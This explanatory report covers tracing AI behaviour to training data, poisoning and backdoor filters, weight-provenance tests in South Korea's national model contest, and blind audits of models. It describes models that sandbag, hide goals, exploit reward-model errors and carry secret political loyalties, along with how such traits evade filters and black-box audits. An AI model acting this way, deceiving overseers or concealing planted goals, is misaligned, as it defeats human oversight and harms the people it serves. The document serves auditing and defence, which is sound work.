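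*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an OLMo model. The index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the software can find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. In an average of 4.5 seconds, the system finds long passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If a benefits model recommended a claims firm, the search might find 300 web pages that name the firm, even if none of them had influenced the recommendation.

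Exact matching also fails when someone changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each renaming interrupted the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the system did much worse than a rival method at finding the true source. Similarly, an insider could evade a search for a firm's name by writing "the advisers opposite the station" instead.

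Searching by meaning might find that phrase. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves training passages whose internal representations resemble those of an answer. Its developers used similarity because estimating the effect of removing a training example was intractable at their scale, so their results don't show that the retrieved passages caused the answer either.

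For a dataset as small as the ministry's, the auditor can have a model read everything. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers paid about $500 for a model to rate 378,000 pairs of answers. At that rate, reading forty thousand conversations would cost about $50.

### From a behaviour back to its examples

Suppose testers have found that the benefits model recommends the firm, and the ministry wants to know which training conversations caused this. The direct test is to remove a conversation, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for each conversation would take forty thousand training runs, and would still miss cases in which any one of several conversations was enough to produce the behaviour.

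Researchers estimate a training example's effect on a model's behaviour, usually by comparing gradients. They compare the direction in which training on the example pushes the weights with the direction that would make the behaviour more likely. The more closely the two directions agree, the higher the example's score.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on GPT-2. They retrained the model 400 times and measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the results, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

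| Method | What it examines | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, worked through backwards | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

TrackStar, the method best suited to very large datasets, is also the least accurate, and those datasets are the hardest to read. But the ministry's fine-tuning is small enough for MAGIC, the most accurate method. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, more than the 100 million assumed for the ministry's conversations. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the model's error on a biosecurity test 21 times as much as removing a random 10%. MAGIC needs saved states of the model from throughout the training run, which a developer that keeps full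 training records would have.

The methods that need less compute have particular trouble when many documents teach the same thing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each method could find the documents that taught a model invented facts. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%.

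Yu and colleagues attribute much of this to averaging, which lets hundreds of irrelevant words in a document outweigh the few that contain the evidence. The usual measure of error makes the problem worse because it multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model has learned to predict the firm's name with 99% confidence, the name counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Ordinary keyword search also did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words. An auditor who knows the firm's name should start with a keyword search.

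### Behaviours with no obvious source

A model's tendency to favour the governing party may be harder to trace to its training data than a tendency to recommend a named firm. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven broad behaviours from a cheaply trained version of OLMo 3, including a liberal lean and a habit of telling people their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples by several methods, removed the top tenth and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing a random tenth. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say such things less often.

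A model that Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems also showed every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, though some were weaker. They suspect that the model had acquired most of these behaviours before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Refusal was also the only behaviour that clearly decreased when they removed the right examples. Their methods also worked when they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model acting as judge identified 97% of the risky examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the misconduct that the mixture had caused.

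The Goodfire researchers had more success with a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 had learned to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when it complied and when it refused, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference. Removing the 30,000 closest matches cut the harmful responses by 63%. Removing everything written by the four worst of the 20 models that had generated the answers cut them by 84%. The researchers could do this only because they knew which model had written each answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) likewise traced many failures of the open model Tülu 3 to patterns in its post-training data.

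Tracing seems to work best when the cause is concentrated in one supplier, model or kind of example, as an engineer's secret batch probably would be. A slight political slant spread through every conversation would probably be harder to trace. Blank and colleagues found that removing up to 60,000 examples barely affected OLMo 3's sycophancy.

The evidence so far on tracing behaviour learned through reinforcement learning is discouraging. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for answering one nonsense word with another, then tried to find the answers responsible. The tracing methods identified the relevant training steps about four to five times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their updates, without considering the behaviour, did at least as well in two of three runs. Tracing to individual answers gave different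 results from run to run, and even when Nautiyal generated new answers from the same checkpoint. This is one researcher's work on a small model, but it is reason enough to repeat any such trace before accusing someone.

### A complete record of poisoned data

A developer can record every item truthfully and still train on poisoned data, because nobody recognised it as poison. Filters are the usual defence, and Banerjee and Aarne work out how good they would need to be. They start with the roughly 287,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, one token in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to supply a thousand times as many:

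287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens

287 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.00029% of the corpus

With a filter that catches 99%, 29 million tokens would be enough, or 0.000029%.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model with five trillion parameters, hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments. It also assumes that the filter never removes clean text. Removing even 0.1% of that text would discard 100 billion tokens, about 350 times as many as the attacker supplied. Banerjee and Aarne expect that even fairly good filters would make the model less capable.

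A third assumption is that the filter has the same chance of catching every poisoned document. An insider who can study the filter can write documents it is likely to miss. Banerjee and Aarne also report that some harmful data has escaped even filters set up to look for it, and that traits can pass between related models through data that looks harmless.

The ministry's small dataset is easier to protect. To get 164 conversations through a filter that caught 99.9% of them, the engineer would have to submit 164,000, four times the size of the whole dataset. She would instead need to know the filter's weaknesses, and she may work alongside the people who wrote it. The auditor should therefore run a second filter that nobody at the developer has seen. Reading the data can also reveal what questioning the model misses, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found with its poisoned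 datasets.

Keeping the training data is useful even if every filter misses the poison. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way, preventing anyone from swapping the model, and auditing the finished weights. Auditors could use the saved data to decide what to test. For example, if one firm appeared in 8% of the conversations about appeals, they would know to ask the model about that firm. Forethought, which describes the note as rough, predicts that swap prevention and audits will ultimately be insufficient without data tracking, and suspects that frontier developers currently rely on audits alone.

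### What EU law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission's template covers the approximate size of the data, the main public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and any use of licensed data, users' data or text written by other models. Developers must also document in more detail where their data came from and how they selected it. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, and companies that build the model into their own products receive a version of it.

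These rules mainly help copyright holders and regulators. The ministry can't tell from a summary that lists web domains whether 250 documents on one of them contain a backdoor. The developer could truthfully state in the summary that it used conversations written by another model without mentioning that some of them recommend a claims firm. The template also doesn't require digests, so nobody can check the summary against the files or the weights.

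The summary might not cover the ministry's fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on forty thousand conversations would use far less than 1%. The ministry will have to obtain the full data history through its contract.

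### Who could still get poisoned data through

Data histories are most useful against the engineer with shares in a claims firm. Her instructions, her filter settings and the rejected conversations would be on record under her name. She might still get a few plausible conversations past a tired reviewer, but she couldn't later deny where they came from, and the ministry could find everything else she had worked on.

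The pipeline team could write conversations by hand and attribute them to an approved model. If the record includes that model's weights, instructions and random seed, the auditor can regenerate a sample of the conversations on the same type of machine and compare the text. If another company hosts the model, she can ask that company for its usage records. The team could avoid both checks by generating the conversations with the approved model and biasing which ones it keeps. The auditor therefore also needs the rejected conversations, and needs to receive digests of every conversation before the team runs the filter.

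Executives can influence the data without falsifying anything, for example by approving a brief that interprets a clause in the governing party's favour, or by buying conversations from a supplier that shares their politics. The ministry can counter this by approving every brief itself and having people from more than one party read a sample of the data. Those precautions apply only to the fine-tuning data. If Rosser and Lee are right that fine-tuning often brings out what a model had already learned, a political slant could come from the base model, and no search of the forty thousand conversations would find its source.

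## Tracing where the weights came from: South Korea's national models

If a slant can come from the base model, the benefits ministry needs to know which one its model was built on. A developer could claim to have pre-trained a model itself when it had started from someone else's weights. In January 2026, two accusations of this kind arose in a competition that South Korea's science ministry was funding.

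### A rule against derivatives

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the competition in June 2025. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without depending on a foreign company. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's budget at about $350 million for chips, data and researchers. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to cut the field roughly every six months until two remained.

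According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry's guidance defined an eligible model as a domestic one whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training, rather than fine-tuning a foreign model. Koreans in the industry called this building "from scratch". In the terms used for the benefits model, this is a rule about the run claim, and an outsider with the right weights can check at least part of that claim.

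### A similarity of 96.8%

The five teams presented their models publicly on 30 December. Two days later Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of Psionic AI, another Korean AI company, alleged online that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, was that the two models' LayerNorm parameters were 96.8% similar in some sections.

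LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers passing through a model within a steady range, then multiplies each one by its own parameter. These multipliers usually start at 1, and training moves them up or down.

Ko's figure was a cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists (the square root of each list's sum of squares). Take these two:

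- (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8)
- (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8)

Knowing whether an entry in the first list is high or low gives no clue about the same entry in the second. Yet the products add up to 4.00 and the squares in each list to 4.16, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.16, or about 0.96. The same happens with any two long, unrelated lists whose entries average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The products average 1 and the squares average 1 + 0.2², which gives:

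cosine similarity ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.96

A standard deviation of 0.18 gives almost exactly Ko's 96.8%. The lists look alike because all their entries are near 1, the value at which most developers start LayerNorm parameters.

Subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine similarity removes this effect. The result is called the Pearson correlation, and for the two short lists it is zero. Most of a model's other weights already average close to zero, so a cosine similarity of 96.8% across those would have been very hard to explain if the models had been trained independently.

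### Upstage opens its records

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered on 2 January in front of about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. He showed training logs and checkpoints, and argued, correctly, that unrelated models tend to have similar LayerNorm parameters.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. According to Digital Today, he said the disputed parameters made up about 0.0004% of the model, or roughly 400,000 out of 100 billion, and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko's figure covered only the disputed parameters. Kim also compared the two models' tokenizers, the vocabularies they use to split text into tokens. Solar's had 196,000 entries and shared about 80,000 of them, or 41%, with the Chinese model's, whereas he said related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. That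 suggests Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep most of the old weights.

The logs and checkpoints were better evidence. Training from scratch would produce a series of checkpoints that starts from random weights and slowly improves. But Upstage chose what to show, and no outsider had held a tamper-evident log since the start of the run.

On 3 January Ko apologised for going public before he had checked further. In the passages The Asia Business Daily quotes, he regretted making the allegation so suddenly but did not say whether he still believed it. A machine-learning researcher at Kakao had posted that Solar was not derived from GLM, and many others in the field found Ko's case unpersuasive. Upstage was probably telling the truth. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said he had seen a bright future for Korean AI in the argument.

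### Naver's encoder

By 6 January Naver was also facing accusations, over its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. The model interprets images using a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reported claims that the encoder's weights closely matched those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen, by Pearson correlation as well as cosine similarity. Unlike the earlier comparison, this one had detected actual reuse, and Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder.

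Naver said in its defence that it had developed the model's core itself. Its technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), describes pre-training the model and then adding multimodal understanding. The company compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had chosen a proven one for compatibility and efficiency. A representative added that Naver could switch to its own encoder later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

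The ministry dropped Naver on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) lists the ministry's criteria. The technical criteria required a team to train its model from start to finish with its own architecture, data and learning process, though it could use open-source tools. The policy and ethical criteria required that no outside licence limit Korean control of the model, and that the team be transparent and comply with open-source licences. The encoders carried no licensing restrictions, but Naver had not trained them from newly initialised weights. In the briefing transcript published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that using outside encoders was common. He objected that Naver had kept the encoders' weights frozen and had not trained them itself. The ministry also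 dropped NC AI because of its benchmark results.

People still disagree about whether Naver had fair warning. Kan and colleagues write that the government decided that even auxiliary parts needed fresh weights only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry maintained that its guidelines included examples and that it had explained the requirement at information sessions. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes Ryu as saying that Naver, as far as he knew, never asked. He also promised more detailed guidelines, perhaps with points for the degree of original training, which suggests that the first version left gaps. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thought the ministry should have tested whether Korea has the right and the ability to modify and run a model, rather than whether someone built it from scratch.

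The ministry had learned of the frozen weights from Naver's disclosure in its technical report. It cleared the other teams after checking their reports too. Ten outside experts had also reviewed training logs, but a check that relies so much on teams' own reports gives them a reason to leave things out.

### The competition in late 2026

Naver accepted the decision and didn't reapply. In June it announced its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). In September the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, 2026).

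The start-up Motif Technologies took the vacant place. In the second evaluation, ten outside experts graded each model and checked whether it met a minimum standard of originality, according to Seo (2026) in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Motif had the best benchmark score on one international index but did worse on usability, and the ministry eliminated it in August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported in October that the third evaluation was under way and that two finalists were due to be chosen in February 2027. A separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for frontier models is to start a month later, and some academics doubt that Korea needs both.

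### Testing for a common ancestor

A better test than Ko's was already available when he made his accusation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) showed how to use two models' weights to test whether their training started from separate sets of random weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which performs a small calculation on the same inputs. Their order is arbitrary because the random starting weights determine whether unit 1 or unit 7 ends up responding to, say, legal language. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so unit 7 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 7 in its parent more than any other unit. The units of two separately trained models would be in the same order only by chance.

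The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then measures how well the pairing preserves the original order. With ten units, an unrelated model would match every unit to the one with the same number about once in 3.6 million tries. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, even a faint tendency towards the original order is very strong evidence that the models are related. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated. An auditor who reports a match only when the p-value is below one in a million will wrongly accuse an honest developer about once in a million comparisons, whatever data the models were trained on.

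Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent. One of the models started from its parent's weights and was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as the parent was trained on. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

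A cheat can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any shuffle has to move both sets together. The auditor matches the two models' units twice, once with each set. If the models are related, both matchings recover the same shuffle; otherwise they disagree. This test also found all 69 related pairs, and it still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. It lacks the mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with that guarantee.

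The second test also works on models with different architectures and on parts of models. It identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller model. The Naver case required a test of individual parts because the company had borrowed one component and trained the rest.

Neither test shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes a newer measure that also withstands such disguises but has the same limitation. For the Korean rule, release dates would usually settle the question. A more serious gap is distillation, in which a developer trains fresh weights on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count the result as independent, so a Korean team that trained its model entirely on a Chinese model's answers would pass.

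### Testing what a model remembers, and in what order

The benefits ministry might have no access to the weights and be able to question the model only through a website. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for that situation. The test works because models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on.

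If Zhipu suspected that Solar came from its model, it could measure how well Solar predicts passages from Zhipu's training data and check whether passages used later in training score higher. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance. The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a million passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, so a result of 0.01 would be ten times the usual noise.

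The test gave p-values of one in 100 million or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The three weakest results came from small models whose further training had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also works, with more effort, when the suspect model returns only words without probabilities.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found an error in the public documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. The documentation says that the model's makers trained it on a dataset without duplicates, but the test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that they used the version with duplicates.

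The test requires the original developer to supply its training data in the order it was used. Many developers would refuse, although a subset such as Wikipedia articles may be enough. To use the test against Upstage, the Korean ministry would have needed Zhipu's help. The ministry could instead have asked Upstage for its own ordered training data and tested Solar for traces of that order. But a positive result would have confirmed only that Upstage had trained Solar on that data. A model that started from GLM's weights and was then trained on the same data could also pass.

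When nobody will share data or weights, an auditor can compare the models' answers. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports results for one such method on 176 models. The method is useful for screening but offers less certainty than inspecting data or weights, partly because models trained separately on similar data can behave alike.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Related models detected | False alarms |
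|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, same architecture | 69 of 69 pairs | At a rate the auditor chooses |
| Two matchings (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | 69 of 69 pairs | About as expected by chance in 141 pairs |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Access to the suspect model, and the original's data in order | All but six of more than 40, at one in 100 million | At a rate the auditor chooses |
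| Similar answers (*Witness Overlap*) | Answers from both models | 146 of 160 pairs | 1 in 2,400 pairs |

### What the Korean ministry could have checked

The science ministry had experts and a rule that outsiders could test, but the first challenge came from another company's chief executive, who used a poor measure. The accused developer then chose the evidence for its own defence. Before the results were due, the ministry could have required all five teams to hand over their weights and had its panel compare them with those of a hundred published models, making 500 comparisons. Related models gave such extreme results in the experiments that the panel could have set a very strict threshold and still expected to detect them. To require this, an authority needs rules on auditors' access, preferably in the contract.

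The benefits ministry could use the same tests in reverse, by naming the base model in its contract and having the auditor check that the delivered model descended from it. This would catch a pipeline team that had substituted another company's model. It would not catch the engineer with shares in a claims firm, because a model that still matches its parent after 750 billion extra tokens will certainly match after 164 extra conversations. It would also miss a preference for the governing party that the developer's leadership had built into the company's own base model, because the benefits model would still descend from that model.

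The Korean evaluation included benchmarks for safety and reliability, but nothing Ko, Upstage or Naver produced in January was evidence about what the models would try to do.

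## Searching the finished model for undeclared goals

An auditor looking for a goal that the specification doesn't mention has to search the finished model without knowing what might be there. Researchers measure how well such searches work by holding blind audits, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and people who don't know the goal try to find it. The organisers vary the auditors' access. Auditors with black-box access can only send the model text and read its replies, while those with white-box access can also inspect its weights and internal activity. Some auditors also get the training data.

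### Four teams and one hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the audited model acquired its goal. It first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the graders in reinforcement learning. The study supposedly listed 52 mistaken preferences that all such graders share, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting its graders' known errors, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

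*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the model's hidden goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and used unusual prompts to get it to reveal the goal. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. One failure doesn't prove that black-box audits are hopeless, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much each helped. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the white-box tools in earlier audits of this model worked by leading auditors back to the training documents that revealed the goal. A pipeline team that had planted a goal would probably remove such documents before handing over the data.

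People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and white-box tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first theory. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

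### When some of the models are innocent

The ministry's auditor won't know whether there is anything to find. The UK AI Security Institute tested that situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly) on some tests. The other three didn't sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

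The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. They then spent up to 80 more hours with permission to train the models, and found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average.

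Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. A hidden loyalty is different from a hidden ability, but the ministry would face the same risk of false accusations. Before relying on an auditor, it could commission a few small models, some with planted biases and some without, and see how many the auditor classifies correctly.

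### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself, flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when questioned. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

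| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with openings from a second model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write users' messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |

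The three best tools are all black-box. They take the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned not to reveal its goals. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked the same questions while posing as an employee of different companies, and found the favouritism. A benefits model that recommends a claims firm only to people in one town with back injuries might likewise invent suspiciously many users who fit that description.

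Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing it were easier to audit than models trained on sample conversations. For conversation-trained models that also received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An engineer who plants sample conversations would produce a model of this harder-to-audit type.

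The scoring is also generous. Every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't include false alarms. An agent can also make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

### A narrow loyalty to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is closer to the ministry's problem, because its models serve one politician. They encourage users to take extreme, harmful actions, but only if the user already holds extreme views and the action would help that politician. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations that met both conditions.

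The auditors had only black-box access, with five levels of prior knowledge. The table gives the detection rate for the most successful technique at each level, by model size in billions of parameters.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 | 7 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
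| The politician's name | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| Both the circumstances and the name | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The first four rows come from scripted prompts, with 30 replies per technique, so 17% is five replies. The last row comes from 20 conversations that Petri ran with each model, and people read the transcripts. Petri's conversations at the first three levels didn't trigger the loyalty either.

The 40% for the smallest model is less impressive than it looks. When Petri had the same information and questioned an ordinary model of that size, with no loyalty training, 70% of the conversations contained loyal-looking replies. Small models often agree with an insistent user, whichever politician the user supports. An auditor who only counted alarming replies would therefore have suspected the ordinary model before the loyal one.

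Changing the politician's name in the prompts helps separate loyalty from general compliance. Auditors with full knowledge and scripted prompts got loyal replies from the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the politician it was loyal to, and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. The ministry's auditor could swap the names of claims firms in the same way, as in the paired questions about political parties.

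An auditor could in principle try every combination of beneficiary and circumstance. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 100,000 conversations. An automated auditor might manage this for a benefits model, but it could find an undeclared goal only if the right beneficiary and circumstance were on the lists.

Three more 7-billion-parameter models learned the loyalty from more diluted data. Petri triggered it in only three of 300 conversations with them, all at the highest level of knowledge. Reading the data worked much better. Another model rated 100 conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. Poisoned conversations made up five of the seven with the top rating when 12.5% of the data was poisoned, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%. A person would have had to read only a few conversations to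 find the poison. These examples openly encouraged political violence, though, and a friendly mention of a claims firm would be much harder to recognise as poison.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. White-box auditors try to work out what these numbers represent.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that detects deception, an auditor would:

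1. collect some texts in which a model is honest and others in which it is deceptive;
2. record the numbers that one layer produces for each text;
3. find a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones;
4. calculate the same sum during new conversations and investigate the high scores.

Earlier researchers have used probes to catch models with simple backdoors. In the UK audit, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but double negatives from models that weren't sandbagging also triggered them. A probe doesn't require a trusted earlier version of the model, but the auditor needs examples of the kind of behaviour they are looking for and ordinary conversations to establish a normal score.

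A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the activity into patterns called features. It learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. The auditor labels a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, and an agent without special tools found this in one of 16 attempts. The agent succeeded in eight attempts when it was given features, which included some for AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Across the whole benchmark, features helped little. Features don't require an earlier version of the model either, but they can miss ideas that were rare in the text the autoencoder learned from, and a planted goal may well be rare.

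The tool Anthropic used to translate Mythos 5.1's internal activity into text is a natural language autoencoder. One copy of a model turns the activity, a list of numbers, into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the numbers accurately. Anthropic gave this tool to an agent auditing the model with the 52 preferences. Without any training data, the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found that the translation mentioned known biases of reward models.

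The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur and check them by other means. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims. They also found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

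If the developer fine-tuned a published model, the auditor can download the original and look for what changed. The auditor has to trust the original, because a bias already in it wouldn't appear as a difference.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) give the original model a small add-on and train it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary requests. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it picks up the strongest and most consistent one, and the original model begins to show the bias openly. In one test, the suspect model had a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta, which Petri detected in 33% of sessions with the suspect model and 100% of sessions with the imitation. For a hidden preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%.

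Larger add-ons did much worse, apparently because they also had room to copy the changes that concealed the bias. The main tests used a model with 3 billion parameters, and Petri had instructions to look for preferences. The add-on also resembled the method that had planted the bias, which probably helped. The technique still worked in some less favourable conditions, including after the suspect model was trained further.

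*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes another approach, which subtracts the old weights from the new and keeps only the dominant direction of change in each matrix. It worked substantially better than earlier tools on the AuditBench models trained on documents.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) make hundreds of copies of the original model, plant a known behaviour in each, and train a single add-on that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. They then attach the add-on to the suspect model and ask it whether it does anything unusual. In their comparison, an agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best black-box tool.

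The add-on was less effective when the behaviour was already in the original model. In a test of two behaviours, it described them correctly 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers had added them later, but 8% and 10% of the time when they had been there from the start.

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can also test how easily the model learns it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, while letting the training change only a small share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form picks it up quickly, while others need more training or more weights. In an open Qwen model known to sometimes claim it had run code when it hadn't, changing 5% of the adjustable weights produced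 64% as much of this behaviour as changing all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

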